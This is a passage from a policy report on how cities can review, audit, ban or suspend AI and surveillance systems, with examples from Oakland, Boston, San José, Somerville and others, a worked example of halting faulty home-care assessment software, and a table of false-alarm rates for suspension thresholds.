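The review also relies heavily on the department's own reports. Draft minutes from April 2026, in the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *June 4 PAC Agenda Packet* (2026), record that the police would add to one report a statement that they had identified no violations of the surveillance policy. This no-fault statement covers only whether the rules for using a tool were followed, not the tool's results.

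Expert staff can't start this process, because it begins when a department asks for a technology or submits its annual report. The ordinance also excludes parking-ticket devices and police dispatch software, so it would be little help to a parking reviewer or a dispatcher who noticed a pattern of mistakes.

### When a department skips the vote

Prior approval works only if departments ask for it. Boston has required council approval for surveillance technology since 2021, but *Councillors to push for tougher rule on police use of surveillance tech* (Miller, 2026) reports that its police repeatedly acquired and used tools without it. In September 2026, all but one of the councillors backed amendments meant to prevent this. San Francisco added safeguards on plate-reader data the following month, but *SF Tightens Flock Camera Rules; Advocate Says It's ‘Performative’* (Sturm, 2026) reports that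 similar laws had failed to stop questionable searches.

Some review bodies can only advise. Berkeley's Police Review Commission has 30 days to consider a surveillance policy, but under the Berkeley Municipal Code the city manager can go ahead even if the commission objects or doesn't respond. The city council still has to approve the policy. An advisory body can make a problem public, which may be enough to sway undecided council members.

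New Bedford, Massachusetts, switched off its license plate readers. In September 2026 its council passed a temporary ordinance to keep them off while it worked on permanent rules, according to Lennon's *City Council passes temporary ordinance continuing Flock shutdown* (2026). The mayor vetoed the ordinance and proposed different rules, which he thought could be "the national model". A lawyer from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) disagreed, according to Bianchi's *Mitchell puts forth his own license plate reader ordinance* (2026). That November, nearby Quincy gave its councillors more oversight of surveillance technology after residents raised concerns about privacy, according to Boston 25 News' *Quincy approves new rules for surveillance cameras, license plate readers* (2026).

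Most of these disputes are about who may watch residents and share their data. Seattle's surveillance ordinance has the same focus, and the city never applied it to the fire department's AI prompts. A council used to asking about privacy may not think to ask how often a system's decisions are wrong.

### San José: questions for the vendor

A city can also use its contracts to get information about a system and the right to stop it. In 2023, San José, California, helped set up the GovAI Coalition, a group of public agencies that share policies and forms for buying AI. On one of these forms, the AI FactSheet, vendors are asked to state what data they used to train and test a system, how they measured its performance and under what conditions it works poorly. The coalition also publishes template contract terms.

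These forms are most useful before a city signs a contract, because a vendor that wants the sale has a reason to answer. The purchasing department can start the review, and the city can refuse to buy if the answers are poor. Small towns benefit most, since on their own they have neither the staff to write such questions nor the buying power to insist on answers.

A FactSheet is still the vendor's own account. If it lists 99 percent accuracy on a national test set and a caseworker finds ten wrong recommendations, the city needs a contract that obliges the vendor to investigate them. The contract must also state whether the city can suspend the system during the investigation and whether it has to keep paying. Without these terms, the system will probably keep running while lawyers for the city and the vendor settle the dispute.

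More disclosure from a vendor also can't settle whether a city should use a technology at all. Oakland North reported that in November 2025 the ACLU and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued San José over its Flock cameras, alleging that their use violated residents' right to privacy.

Ending a contract may not remove the equipment. In August 2026, residents of El Cerrito, California, were demanding that Flock take down cameras still on the streets past the deadline, according to Bailey (2026), in *El Cerrito residents demand removal of Flock surveillance cameras past deadline*. A contract should therefore let the city cut off a system's data or power without waiting for the vendor.

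### Auditors and inspectors general

Auditors can usually choose what to examine and obtain records that staff and residents can't, as Gothenburg's auditors and the Los Angeles police inspector general did. But they can normally only recommend changes, and the system keeps running while they work. Rotterdam kept using its welfare model for months after its auditors reported.

Audits have more effect when someone with authority acts on the findings. Mountain View, California, decided to end its Flock contract after an audit found that federal agencies could access the city's camera data without the police department's knowledge, according to a caption in Local News Matters.

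Santa Cruz paused only its participation in Flock's statewide search after discovering that federal agencies could access its data. The police chief said there was no evidence that federal agents had used the city's data. A city can make a partial stop like this sooner than a full one because it gives up less if the worry proves unfounded.

An auditor can help a caseworker because the auditor is outside the project. But an audit can take months, and the auditor may have many other subjects to cover. A city could let staff send suspected patterns straight to the auditor and require the department to respond to an interim finding within days.

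### Somerville's draft ban

In November 2026 councillors in Somerville, Massachusetts, introduced a draft ordinance on the city's use of AI. It would ban AI-written police reports and automated housing decisions, according to *Somerville AI Oversight Ordinance Targets City Hall Use* (Cortez, 2026). Green calls such bans red lines, for uses that no amount of accuracy or human review would make acceptable. Oakland has banned predictive policing and software that recognises people's faces, voices or other features from a distance.

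Under a ban, nobody has to argue about a system's error rate, gather evidence, start a review or persuade a council to suspend the system, and the city has no right to run it in the meantime. But people may still dispute which systems the ban covers. If software ranks housing applicants and an official approves the top ten, the city could call the software a support tool, as Gothenburg did, and argue that the ban does not apply.

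Somerville already has a law that gives the council control over surveillance technology. It was the third city in Massachusetts to adopt one, after Cambridge and Lawrence, according to Privacy SOS's *Victory! Somerville passes surveillance oversight ordinance*. The new draft would cover uses of AI unrelated to surveillance. North Adams is also considering an AI ordinance, though neither city's draft has yet stopped a system. The North Adams council president, Ashley Shade, describes that city's ordinance as "a starting point" in iBerkshires' *North Adams Looks to Regulate AI Use in Public Systems*.

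### What a power to halt needs

The authority to halt a system should belong to a named person or office. If the rules mention only "the city", the department head, mayor and council can each wait for another to act or, as in New Bedford, work against each other. The holder also needs a deputy, because a fault can occur while the holder is away.

That decision-maker should be outside the project. Someone who bought a system, promised savings from it or manages its budget has reasons to explain away bad results. An auditor, a deputy city manager or a council committee would be less committed to it, but would still need advice from people who know the work.

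The rule should state in advance what triggers a test and what triggers a halt. Otherwise managers can dismiss warnings, as Gothenburg's did. A trigger can combine staff reports, overrides and residents' appeals. AI Now Institute's *Ban or Restrict Local Government Use of Harmful AI Technologies* recommends appeals to a human reviewer and a right to correct wrong information. A city should count successful appeals as evidence.

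People who depend on the service need something to replace the system while it is off. For welfare, this might mean paper forms and a rule that existing payments continue. For emergency calls, it means going back to the dispatcher's questions. A city will find it very hard to halt a system if it has dismissed the staff who could do the work by hand.

The contract should set a deadline for the vendor's answer and specify the consequences of missing it. Otherwise the vendor can prolong the dispute without penalty. The answer should address each disputed case, not just repeat that the system works as specified.

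Finally, staff need protection from reprisal. Oakland's ordinance forbids punishing employees who report in good faith that someone has broken its rules, but a dispatcher who thinks a prompt is dangerous may not be reporting a breach of any rule. A Massachusetts bill comes closer to protecting that dispatcher. Medford City Council's *Resolution to Support the Fostering Artificial Intelligence Responsibility Act* (2025) describes the bill as protecting workers who refuse or question AI-generated instructions.

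MoveTheNeedle.news' *UN smart city AI toolbox puts people in charge of public decisions* (2026) summarises a toolbox that two United Nations agencies launched for city governments on 4 November 2026. According to the toolbox, officials need enough understanding to question an output, enough time to consider it and the authority to depart from it. Residents' complaints should reach someone who can act. For uses such as housing and welfare, the toolbox also recommends independent reviews and consultation with the people affected.

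### From a caseworker's report to a restart

Suppose a city uses software to recommend how many hours of home help older and disabled residents should get. The software handles 600 assessments a month, and a caseworker makes the final decision in each. Under the city's rule, if someone reports five similar errors in writing, the deputy city manager must order a test of 100 randomly chosen recommendations. If seven or more prove wrong, the deputy must suspend the system.

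A caseworker notices that the software recommends too few hours for people who live with a partner, even when the partner is too ill to help. She overrides it in six cases and sends the file numbers to the deputy manager. Officials from another team then re-decide 100 recent assessments without seeing the software's recommendations. They find 11 that were wrong, nine of them for people living with a partner. This 11 percent error rate is above the city's limit, although the true rate could plausibly be from about 6 to 19 percent.

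Twelve days after her report, the deputy manager suspends the system for everyone. Caseworkers return to the old assessment form, which takes half an hour longer, and give priority to patients waiting to leave hospital. To free up time, the city postpones routine reviews of people already receiving help and leaves their hours unchanged.

The vendor has ten working days to answer, and it correctly replies that the software is working as specified. The specification counts any other adult in the home as a carer, but nobody included a question about whether that adult could lift someone out of bed. The caseworker found the problem without seeing any code because she had met the partners.

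The vendor adds the question. Staff then test the new version on pairs of invented residents who differ only in the partner's health. Next they run it in the background on 100 new cases, decide those cases by hand and compare the answers. Two recommendations are wrong. That result is compatible with a true error rate of up to 7 percent, so the deputy manager allows a restart but orders another sample a month later. The city also reassesses everyone who has a partner and received a recommendation from the old version, because fixing the software doesn't help people who have already received too little.

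The suspension lasts five weeks and affects about 700 assessments. It adds 350 hours of work, equivalent to nearly two full-time caseworkers for the period. The city could also have reduced the harm before the suspension. Most of the errors involved residents who live with a partner. If they make up 30 percent of residents, setting aside the software's advice for them during the first 12 days would have taken about 36 extra hours.

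If the test had found only two errors, the software would have stayed on. The caseworker might still have been right, because a random sample of 100 would include only about 30 people with partners. The rule should let her ask for a separate sample of that group and protect her even if that sample contains no errors.

### What halting costs

A power to halt will sometimes stop a system that works well enough. Suppose the city in this example considers a 2 percent error rate acceptable. The table gives the chance that a test of 100 random cases would trigger a suspension under two possible limits:

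| True error rate | Suspend at 5 errors | Suspend at 7 errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (acceptable) | 5% | 0.4% |
| 5% | 56% | 23% |
| 10% | 98% | 88% |

If the city ran this test every month, a 5 percent chance of a false alarm each time would give it a 47 percent chance of suspending an acceptable system at least once in a year. With a limit of seven errors, the yearly chance falls to about 5 percent, but the city is then more likely to miss a system that is wrong 5 percent of the time. Larger samples would reduce both mistakes but take more staff time. A city should accept more false alarms for a system that can send an ambulance to the wrong place than for one that sorts requests to repair potholes.

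Delay has drawbacks even when the decision is right. Oakland's police said they needed more cameras to keep reducing crime. If they were right, residents lost that benefit while the contract was unsigned. Suspending a system can also bring back a process with its own biases, as it did in Amsterdam. Whoever can halt a system should therefore compare it with whatever will replace it rather than with a perfect service.

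Reviews also take work, and cities with many small AI tools can't examine each one as thoroughly as they would a welfare model. The UN toolbox proposes a "traffic light" approach, with lighter safeguards for tasks such as drafting and transcription. This is sensible, but a city can put a tool in the wrong category. The faulty Copilot summary that could have affected someone's care plan, for example, might well have counted as drafting.

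Paper compliance is harder to measure. A department can fill in every section of an impact report and name an official who may halt the system without ever testing whether that official could do it. The written justifications Green wants could also become a formality if nobody checks the evidence in them. As a simple precaution, the city can switch the software off for a day, at a quiet time, and see whether staff can still do the work.
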